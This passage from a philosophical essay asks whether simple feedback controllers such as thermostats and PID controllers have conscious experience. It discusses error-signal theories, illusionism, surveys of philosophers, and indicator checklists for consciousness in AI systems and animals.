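A more direct argument starts from the controller's error signal. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, explains the mind as a collection of control systems, each of which keeps something near a target. They hold that any system that controls injury has an error signal equivalent to pain, and any system that controls danger has one equivalent to fear.

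People who accept that the controller has some experience use this to argue that cows and rats have feelings. We believe that other people feel fear because they behave as we do when afraid and have similar bodies. If a cow also has a system that produces a stronger signal as danger increases, and the signal drives similar behaviour, proponents see little reason to think that the cow's fear feels very different from ours.

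They exclude animals that only respond to fixed triggers, such as a hypothetical arthropod that freezes for exactly 2.5 seconds whenever a shadow passes over it but ignores every other threat. It isn't trying to reduce any error, so it probably feels nothing like fear.

This test doesn't exclude a thermostat, because a thermostat reduces an error. That error is in temperature, so by the same reasoning it would be more like feeling cold than like pain. The error in a laptop's fan controller would be closer to pain because the controller protects the processor from damage.

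The comparison with people could keep the argument from extending to thermostats. Unlike a fan controller, a cow has a brain much like a person's, cries out, and learns to avoid what hurt it. Slime Mold Time Mold are less sure about squid and clams, which resemble people less. But they also argue that every organism regulates itself, and that this suggests a feedback loop, an error signal and therefore "some kind of emotion". They mention nervous systems only as evidence of feedback loops, so this second argument doesn't exclude a thermostat, which has a feedback loop without a nervous system. A reader commenting on the post objected that plants regulate their salt levels much as thermostats regulate temperature, although most researchers don't consider plants conscious.

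The human body provides a better objection, because it doesn't depend on judgements about plants or machines. The body constantly corrects its own blood pressure, and people normally feel nothing when it does. If that's right, an error signal isn't enough for feeling. A defender could say that the blood-pressure system has feelings that don't belong to the person. Chalmers gives this kind of answer about unconscious processing in the brain. But then a person's report of feeling nothing could never count against the theory.

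Steven Byrnes, in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, doubts that emotions are error signals. He notes that angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which would be strange if they were trying to reduce an error. He also describes a group of brain cells involved in hunger, which are excited by signals from an empty stomach and inhibited by signals from a full gut and from body fat. These cells affect the desire to eat, pain tolerance and heat production. Byrnes considers this feedback control, but he doesn't think it contains a set-point or an error signal in any straightforward sense. So even in animals, feelings may not correspond to the number that a PID controller computes.

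Byrnes asks whether Slime Mold Time Mold would extend moral concern to a thermostat made from a strip of two metals. He means the question as an objection, but they could answer yes.

### "Yes, even thermostats"

In an online forum discussion about whether language models are conscious, one participant proposed that closed-loop feedback is what deserves to be called consciousness. Another asked whether this included thermostats, and the first replied, "Yes, even thermostats."

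A critic objected that this only redefined "consciousness", because anyone can choose a property, such as existing, modelling the world or communicating, and call everything that has it conscious. The critic asked what the claim added about thermostats beyond the fact that they have feedback loops. The defender answered that "consciousness" is vague and that closed-loop feedback is a more precise account of what people mean by it.

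Making a vague word more precise can be useful, as when chemists improved on the everyday idea of an acid with a definition that explained why different acids react in similar ways. But people who ask whether a thermostat is conscious already know that it has a feedback loop. They want to know whether there is something it is like to be a thermostat. If the defender means only that it has a loop, nobody disagrees, but to claim that it also has an experience, he needs a reason to think that the two go together.

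The claim that a controller has some experience is only a choice of words unless it connects feedback loops to experiences that we can check in people. For example, it might predict which of the body's many loops a person can feel, or that breaking a certain loop would remove one experience and leave others intact. The simplest version predicts that every loop comes with experience, but the loop that regulates blood pressure seems to be a counterexample, since people don't normally feel it working.

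In earlier essays, the defender had set a higher standard. He thought that a steam engine with a governor, which has one loop, did not have enough for phenomenal consciousness. He then imagined adding a second governor that stopped the first from reversing the throttle within a second of its last change. He thought the resulting simple memory and loop within a loop were enough. By that standard, an on-off thermostat with one switching temperature fails, but a PID controller arguably passes because its running sum forms a loop inside the larger one. One loop does differ from two, but no evidence about experience supports putting the boundary at either.

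### How many subjects, and what they would feel

Anyone who accepts that controllers have experiences must decide how to count those experiences. Engineers often connect two controllers in a cascade. In an oven, the first might compare the air temperature with the dial setting and calculate how hot the heating element should be. The second then adjusts the power to bring the element to that temperature.

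There could be two subjects, one subject made of both controllers, or all three. On Chalmers's unrestricted theory there seem to be at least three, since each controller carries information and so does the pair. IIT allows only one subject in any overlapping set, so on that theory the number depends on how the circuits affect one another. If signals pass only from the first controller to the second, the pair can't form a single subject. But to keep the oven from overheating, engineers often add a signal in the other direction, which stops the first controller adding to its running sum when the element can't get any hotter. That signal could make the pair a candidate for a single subject, which might then replace the two separate ones.

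The theories that grant a controller experience also disagree about what it would feel. Its experience would be about the temperature on Dretske's account, but not on IIT. On Chalmers's theory, the experience would have the structure of the controller's information, but we couldn't imagine what it was like. He compares us to a blind person trying to imagine sight.

### Whether the experience would matter

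Even if ovens have experiences, which might make people worry about harming them, those experiences may not be pleasant or unpleasant. Muehlhauser lists having experiences and having pleasant or unpleasant ones as separate possible grounds for moral concern. One of his examples is Phenumb, a fictional character who is conscious but has no conscious feelings when his desires are satisfied or frustrated. Phenumb might see a sunset without feeling pleased to see it.

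A controller could be like Phenumb with almost everything except experience removed. Its experience might be a bare difference between one state and another that felt neither good nor bad. Someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter would then have no reason to care how the oven was treated. Someone who values experience for its own sake might have a reason, but it would be hard to say what would be good for the oven.

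Even if the controller has some experience, nothing in the PID law shows that being 3 degrees too cold is painful and not just less enjoyable. The controller acts to reduce its error, as people act to reduce pain, but people also act to get things they enjoy. Byrnes points out, in discussing the goals of AI systems, that minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. We can therefore describe the controller as reducing a bad state or as increasing a good one without changing the arithmetic.

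Muehlhauser also mentions a short program that does nothing except keep increasing a variable called `my_pain`. The controller's running sum behaves similarly while a room stays too cold, but it also determines how much heat the room gets, which makes it a slightly better candidate for a feeling. However, the sum also stays high in cold weather after the room has settled at the right temperature, so if a high sum were painful, the controller would suffer most when it was holding that temperature on the coldest days.

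If the present error were painful instead, we could easily help the controller by turning the dial to match the current temperature. The error would fall to zero at once, though the room would be as cold as before. Someone who cared about the controller would have reason to do this, silly as it sounds, if the error were the only thing that mattered to it.

The number of controllers might still seem worrying, since people install perhaps billions of control loops a year. Suppose 10 billion are in use, the chance that they suffer is one in a million, and each would suffer a thousandth as much as a mouse in pain. The expected suffering would then equal that of ten such mice. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would equal that of 10,000. Nobody has any evidence for choosing between these chances. Muehlhauser had far more evidence about fish than anyone has about ovens, and he still wasn't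 sure how anyone should act on his estimates for animals.

### No further fact

All of this assumes that there is a definite fact about whether the controller has experiences. Some philosophers deny this, but Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that consciousness can't be indefinite in the way that baldness can. We can explain a borderline case of baldness by counting hairs, but on his view nothing more basic could explain a borderline case of experience in the same way.

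Muehlhauser assumes the opposite. He compares consciousness to life, which has a fuzzy boundary, rather than to water, which is sharply defined as H₂O. A virus has genes and evolves, but it can't reproduce without a host cell. Once biologists know this, they don't also have to discover whether it is really alive. Similarly, if we know that a controller stores an error and acts on it, but can't learn or monitor itself, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it is conscious.

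Albantakis makes the usual objection that a system either feels something or doesn't, however faint the feeling. One reply is that we can't picture a borderline case because any experience we picture is a definite one. That might be a limit of our imagination rather than a fact about consciousness. If experience consists in what a brain does, and a brain can do those things to different degrees, we should expect borderline cases even if we can't imagine them.

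Muehlhauser also assumes illusionism, the view that experiences don't really have the special, indescribable qualities they seem to have. According to illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, people have complicated reactions to the world and to their own brain states, and introspection misleads them into thinking there is something more. On this view, nobody needs to look for these special qualities in the oven, because people's experiences don't have them either.

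The main objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would still hurt, because seeming to feel a burn is already an experience. Illusionists reply that this takes "seeming" to mean feeling, which is the point in dispute. On their account, a burn's seeming painful consists of the person judging that it is painful, being unable to ignore it, wanting it to stop, and so on. They don't deny that burns are terrible. Critics find this account unbelievable because it appears to leave out the pain itself, and illusionists answer that their theory predicts this reaction.

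People and ovens still differ greatly under illusionism. A person reacts to a burn in a huge range of ways, while the controller changes one number and adjusts the heat. The controller also has no introspection that could mislead it, so it lacks even the illusion of experience. The boundary of consciousness can be vague without making every simple device a borderline case, just as baldness begins at no exact number of hairs but a billiard ball is clearly hairless. An illusionist can reasonably say that the controller isn't conscious, meaning only that it does hardly any of the things people do when they are in pain.

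## What the judgement that a controller is not conscious can prove

Illusionists at least give a reason for saying that the controller isn't conscious. Most people who use a controller to argue against a theory just treat step 4, that a PID controller has no experiences, as obvious. Their argument against step 1 is no stronger than that judgement.

The probability someone can give step 1 depends heavily on how sure they are of step 4. Steps 1, 2 and 4 can't all be true, so the probabilities a consistent person gives them can add up to at most 2. Someone who is 90% sure of step 2, that the controller represents and remembers something, and 95% sure of step 4 can give step 1 a probability of at most 15%. If they are only 60% sure of step 4, the limit rises to 50%.

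### What the judgement rests on

The judgement often rests on intuition alone. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) notes that many philosophers doubt or deny that machines could have experiences with felt qualities, but only occasionally argue for this. Some of them think philosophers have more or less solved the problem of such experiences for human beings.

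An intuition is good evidence if people would probably not have had it if the facts had been different. A nurse who misjudges a patient's pain can learn of her mistake from the patient, and her later judgements may improve. Nobody gets this kind of correction about ovens. If ovens had faint experiences, they would presumably heat food in the same way, and people would find the idea of a conscious oven just as absurd. The intuition that ovens are not conscious therefore gives little reason by itself to favour either answer.

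People tend to see minds where there are none. *From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that evolution may have favoured this tendency because overlooking a real agent could do more harm than imagining one. But the tendency responds to things that seem to act with a purpose, and a controller hidden behind an oven's dial shows people very little that seems purposeful, so the tendency adds little weight to their judgement that the controller is not conscious.

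A better reason for the judgement is that the controller is very unlike the systems we have grounds to call conscious. Each of us knows that we have experiences, and we can reasonably infer that other people and other mammals do too, because they have brains like ours and behave similarly when hurt. We have no comparable reason to think that an oven has experiences.

Having no reason to believe something isn't always a reason to disbelieve it. If someone has searched a room and found no sign of a cat, there probably isn't one, but if nobody has looked inside, the lack of any sign is much weaker evidence. Nobody knows how to test an oven for experience, so a judgement about whether it has any depends heavily on how likely that seemed beforehand. Someone who thinks experience requires a complicated brain will consider it very unlikely, while a panpsychist may not.

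Other people deny that the oven is conscious because they already accept a theory, such as the view that only living things are conscious. This is a good reason if the theory is well supported. But that theory already implies that step 1 is false, because a device can represent and remember things without being alive. The oven example then illustrates what the theory implies and adds no evidence for it.

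### What surveys show

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), Sytsma and Machery tested whether ordinary people think about experience as philosophers do by asking them about a simple robot called Jimmy. Philosophers put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category because there is something it is like to do either, and they often say this is obvious to anyone who considers their own case. In a later account, *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma and Machery explain that if it were obvious, people without philosophical training should treat the two states alike.

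Sytsma (2018) reports in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that participants readily said that a robot saw red but denied that it felt pain. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people closely connect experience with valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant.

The ambiguity objection is that "seeing red" can mean either having an experience of red or merely detecting it, as a colour sensor does. Participants who said that the robot Jimmy saw red may have meant only that it could detect red. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also found limits to what researchers can learn by asking people about robots, though he agreed that ordinary people don't share the standard philosophical idea of qualia.

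On either interpretation, the answers about red don't support step 4. If participants meant that Jimmy experienced red, then ordinary people are willing to say that a simple machine has some experiences, and they might also say that an oven experiences heat. If they meant only that Jimmy detected red, their answers weren't about experience. The answers about pain do support the view that simple machines don't suffer, but a controller could still have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

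The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about a wider range of things. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the wording as "for which groups are some members conscious?" *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports these results:

| Group | Philosophers who said that some members are conscious |
|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% |
| Cats | 89% |
| Newborn babies | 84% |
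| Fish | 65% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Plants | 7% |
| Current AI systems | 3% |
| Particles | 2% |

Thermostats aren't on this list, and the nearest comparison is the AI systems of 2020. Almost nobody called those conscious, but at least 36% of respondents accepted future AI systems as conscious without accepting current ones. These philosophers can't have believed that machines are never conscious. They presumably thought that the machines of 2020 lacked something, or weren't sure that those machines had it, so their answers depended on some idea of what consciousness requires.

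The smallest percentages are hard to interpret, because 5% of respondents didn't say that adult humans are conscious. *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out another oddity: far fewer respondents called particles conscious than accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. Some of those who favour panpsychism may think particles have only an ingredient of experience.

The share of philosophers who think an animal is conscious declines gradually from cats to worms, which suggests that they judge partly by similarity to people. That is a sensible way to judge animals, but it becomes less informative the less a thing resembles people. Surveys can show how widely people share a judgement, but not whether it is correct, because asking more people doesn't help when none of them can check whether the thing is conscious.

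### Small networks as a test for theories

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) turned the 2007 small network argument into one of four tests for theories of consciousness.

1. Does the theory explain why people are conscious of something in some conditions but not in others, as when a second picture stops them from seeing the first?
2. If the theory requires loops, how could an experiment support it, given that a system without loops can produce the same behaviour?
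3. What does the theory imply about tiny networks that meet its conditions?
4. Which systems other than awake human beings are conscious, according to the theory?

Under the third test, a theorist who denies that the tiny network is conscious has to admit that the theory's conditions aren't sufficient, and then find what is missing. A theorist who accepts that it is conscious needs a rule for which small systems count, and also has to explain why people seem to have only one consciousness, a question raised in the 2007 paper.

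Doerig and colleagues consider any rule for small systems arbitrary, because researchers know of no tiny network that is conscious at some times and not at others, and so cannot compare the two states.

This test is fairer than the original argument because it doesn't assume that the networks are unconscious. But the point about comparison also counts against step 4, because if researchers have no data that could show that a tiny network is conscious, they also have no data that could rule it out.

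Doerig and colleagues applied the tests to 13 theories and sorted them by their main difficulty.

| Main difficulty | Theories |
|---|---|
| Doesn't explain the difference between conscious and unconscious cases | Neural Darwinism, and a theory based on quantum processes in neurons |
| A system without loops could behave the same way | Integrated information theory, recurrent processing theory |
| Tiny networks meet the conditions | Global workspace, higher-order, predictive processing and adaptive resonance theories |
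| Unclear which other systems qualify | Attention schema theory, a theory based on interaction with the environment, Damasio's theory of the self, and two theories about particular parts of the brain |

The last two difficulties are hard to avoid together, because a precise theory tends to count tiny networks as conscious, while a vague one leaves its implications for other systems unclear. Doerig and colleagues say that if a higher-order thought is just a second stage of processing that represents the first, then any two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is a thought in the ordinary human sense, higher-order thought theory avoids this result but has to explain what makes something a thought and which other systems have them.

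Describing the human brain precisely doesn't solve the problem either. Doerig and colleagues show a scan of a man who lives an ordinary life and is plainly conscious, though his brain volume is much smaller than normal. If a theory ties consciousness to a particular brain structure, its supporters have to say what that structure does and whether some other structure could do the same.

Commentators generally accepted the first test but disputed the others. Naccache (2020), who helped develop the brain-based version of global workspace theory, was pleased with how the theory did overall and proposed a way for it to answer the small network argument.

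*Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) objects that most of the tests aren't neutral between theories, because they ask whether different systems could perform the same function. The reply argues that researchers should instead judge a theory by how well its proposed mechanism explains consciousness.

This is a reasonable standard for theories about human brains. An explanation of how a petrol engine moves a car can be correct even though electric cars exist, but we can't infer from it what every car must have. Similarly, a theory that explains human consciousness well may still leave open whether an oven is conscious.

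### What experiments on people can establish

Most evidence for these theories comes from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in the same kind of brain. For example, a second picture may keep a person from seeing the first on some trials but not others. If a signal spreads widely through the brain only when the person sees the first picture, that spread may be what makes the processing conscious.

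This doesn't show that the same kind of spread would produce experience in a car or an oven. The person in the experiment is awake, has a living body and a normal memory, and can report what they see. Any of these conditions might also be necessary for experience, in which case the spread would not be enough on its own. The experiment can't test this because the conditions are the same on every trial.

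The small network argument uses a network that has the one feature that made a difference in people, such as feedback or broadcast, and almost nothing else. The experiments held everything else constant, so they don't show that the feature is sufficient on its own. Any theory on which it is sufficient goes beyond its evidence and is vulnerable to the argument, however good the experiments were.

The experiments are a better argument against one version of step 1 than the oven is. When each eye receives a different picture, a person may see only one of them. Doerig and colleagues report that people can learn about features of the other picture even if they never see it during the experiment. The brain has represented the picture and kept some information about it, but the person has had no experience of it.

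So representing and remembering something isn't enough to make someone conscious of it. This conclusion relies on people's reports of what they saw, not on anyone's opinion about whether ovens are conscious. It doesn't refute step 1, which is only the claim that a system that represents and remembers something has some experiences. The people in the experiment did have experiences, including of the picture they saw.

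Birch argues that, on one form of materialism, the concept of experience doesn't settle which of several physical properties it refers to. Evidence from humans doesn't settle it either, because these properties always occur together in fully conscious humans. But the sets of animals that have each one are very different, so he concludes that there may be no definite answer about the moral status of many animals other than mammals.

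People might try to find out what consciousness requires by examining their own experiences. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that every experience might need to have. One is being available for reasoning, planning, speech or memory. Another is being able to interact flexibly with other thoughts and experiences, rather than only forming part of a simple reflex. The controller's error affects only the heat, so either requirement would probably exclude the controller.

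But Schwitzgebel argues that we can't learn which of the ten are essential by introspecting or by analysing the concept of consciousness. Introspection shows a person only their own experiences. Even if all of those experiences can interact flexibly with other thoughts, something very different from a person might have experiences that can't.

### The specificity problem

In *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), Henry Shevlin points out that animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same mental architecture as people, so anyone who applies a theory of consciousness to them has to decide how much of the human detail matters. He calls this the specificity problem. *The specificity problem* (2022), a summary of his argument, asks whether a global workspace needs planning, self-awareness or memory for particular events.

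This creates a dilemma, because a theorist can read each theory's conditions loosely or strictly.

| Theory | A loose reading, and what it includes | A strict reading, and what it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Any internal feedback: a PID controller | Feedback between visual areas of the cerebral cortex: octopuses |
| Higher-order | Any state that represents another of the system's states: a controller that flags a faulty sensor | A thought that uses concepts of oneself and of seeing: babies and dogs |
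| Global workspace | Competition and broadcast: a car's message network | Broadcast to planning, speech and memory for particular events: babies and dogs |

This is Block's choice between liberalism and chauvinism, applied to theories with experimental support. More experiments of the same kind won't remove the choice, because every participant has all the human details.

Many possible conditions lie between the two extremes. For example, a workspace theorist could require that broadcast information help a system learn new responses to new kinds of things. Dogs would meet this condition and a basic PID controller would not, which is the result most people want.

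But if the theorist chose that condition because dogs meet it and controllers don't, the theory can't provide evidence that dogs are conscious or that controllers aren't. It also gives little help with bees or worms, because slightly different conditions give different answers about them and there is no agreed answer for choosing between the conditions.

Shevlin considers four ways to deal with the problem before turning to Birch's "theory-light" approach. Birch starts from the modest assumption that conscious perception makes certain abilities easier, then looks for those abilities in animals. Shevlin defends a modified version in which theories still help researchers interpret what they find.

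The approach is more useful for bees than for oven controllers. If bees have a whole group of abilities that people seem to need consciousness for, that is some evidence that bees are conscious. A PID controller has none of these abilities, so the approach gives no reason to think it is conscious. But a very simple conscious system could also lack abilities that consciousness makes easier, so their absence doesn't show that the controller has no experience.

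### Checklists of indicators

Another way to deal with uncertainty about theories is to use many of them at once. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this in 2023 by listing indicators of consciousness for AI systems. According to Simon and Long's *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, the team took conditions from five theories, including global workspace theory and higher-order theories, and also considered agency and having a body. The more of these indicators a system has, the more confident we should be that it is conscious.

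The team found that none of the AI systems they examined had every indicator, but no indicator seemed impossible to build in the near future. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations. They also assumed that some of the conditions in current theories are necessary for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that both this list of indicators and the 2025 work that followed it depend on philosophical assumptions that not everyone accepts.

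A checklist avoids a weakness of the single theories, because a simple device can't score high by meeting one condition. For instance, Simon and Long report that the language models they examined lacked an indicator from recurrent processing theory. If any internal loop counts, a PID controller might have that indicator because of its running sum. But on a checklist, that indicator would count for very little without the others.

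The checklist still has the specificity problem. Someone has to decide whether the running sum is the right kind of loop, and make a similar decision about every other item. The total also doesn't show how many items are enough for consciousness. A low score on a list taken from human consciousness shows only that the controller is unlike a person, which was already clear.

### How a thermostat scores 0.000

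*From cacophony to hierarchy* turns its 37 indicators into a probability that a system is conscious. It groups theories by whether they make consciousness depend on behaviour, computation, physical causes within the system, the workings of a living organism, or the organism's interaction with its environment. The model calculates a probability for each group, then averages them, weighting each by how likely the user thinks that group is to be right. In the main examples, each group has a weight of 20%.

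The thermostat has two indicators, a response that adjusts to the situation and a kind of self-regulation. It scores 0.000, compared with 1.000 for a human and 0.913 for a fly. With these equal weights, a language model scores 0.397 on a generous reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one. The researchers chose each system's indicators for illustration and did not collect measurements.

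A simplified calculation shows how the thermostat's number gets so small. Suppose each indicator a system has doubles the odds that it is conscious, and each one it lacks halves them. If the odds start even, having two indicators and lacking 35 brings them to 1 to 2³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. The real model is more complicated, but it also multiplies the evidence from separate indicators.

This multiplication treats the indicators within each group as independent once we know whether the system has the organisation that the group's theories require. But a system with no model of itself can hardly monitor its own thinking, so lacking both shouldn't count as two pieces of independent evidence. If the 35 missing indicators provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the simplified calculation would give odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%.

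The paper also gives a reason to ignore some of the missing indicators, which is that an indicator shouldn't count either way in a kind of system where it can't be tested. Several of the behavioural indicators are conversation tests, and a thermostat can't hold a conversation whether or not it feels anything. Yet the published tool uses the same set of strengths, based on humans, for every system.

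According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a thermostat is not conscious, however anyone weights the indicators. But supporters of integrated information theory wouldn't calculate the answer this way. Their theory allows a thermostat with two switching temperatures to have a faint experience at some temperatures, yet they could give all the weight to the indicators for physical causes and still get a score of almost zero. Those indicators include a model of the world and a model of oneself, which the theory doesn't require for minimal experience.

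The researchers describe the thermostat and the human as checks of face validity, meaning that the method should give sensible answers in cases that seem clear. This is a reasonable use of the thermostat. Someone testing bathroom scales might first check that they read zero when empty. If they read 40 kilograms, they would be no use for weighing people.

But the person testing the scales can see that nothing is on them, while the researchers have no independent way to see that a thermostat has no experience. If the thermostat had scored 0.9, they would presumably have concluded that something was wrong with the method. They would therefore have ended up with a low score whether or not thermostats have experiences, so the score can't be evidence that thermostats have none.

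The fly shows that agreement with common opinion isn't the only standard for judging the method. The fly scored 0.913, though only 35% of philosophers counted it as conscious. The score and the percentage measure different things, but a high score for a fly isn't an obvious mistake in the way that one for a thermostat would seem to be. People are much more certain about thermostats than about flies, and the argument against step 1 needed to justify that certainty.

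The researchers recognise a similar danger in discussing intelligence. If we believe that certain animals are conscious partly because they are clever, we can't simply use those animals to show that consciousness and cleverness go together. They answer that the case for mammals and birds also rests on their brains resembling ours in relevant ways. Nobody has a comparable second source of evidence that thermostats feel nothing.
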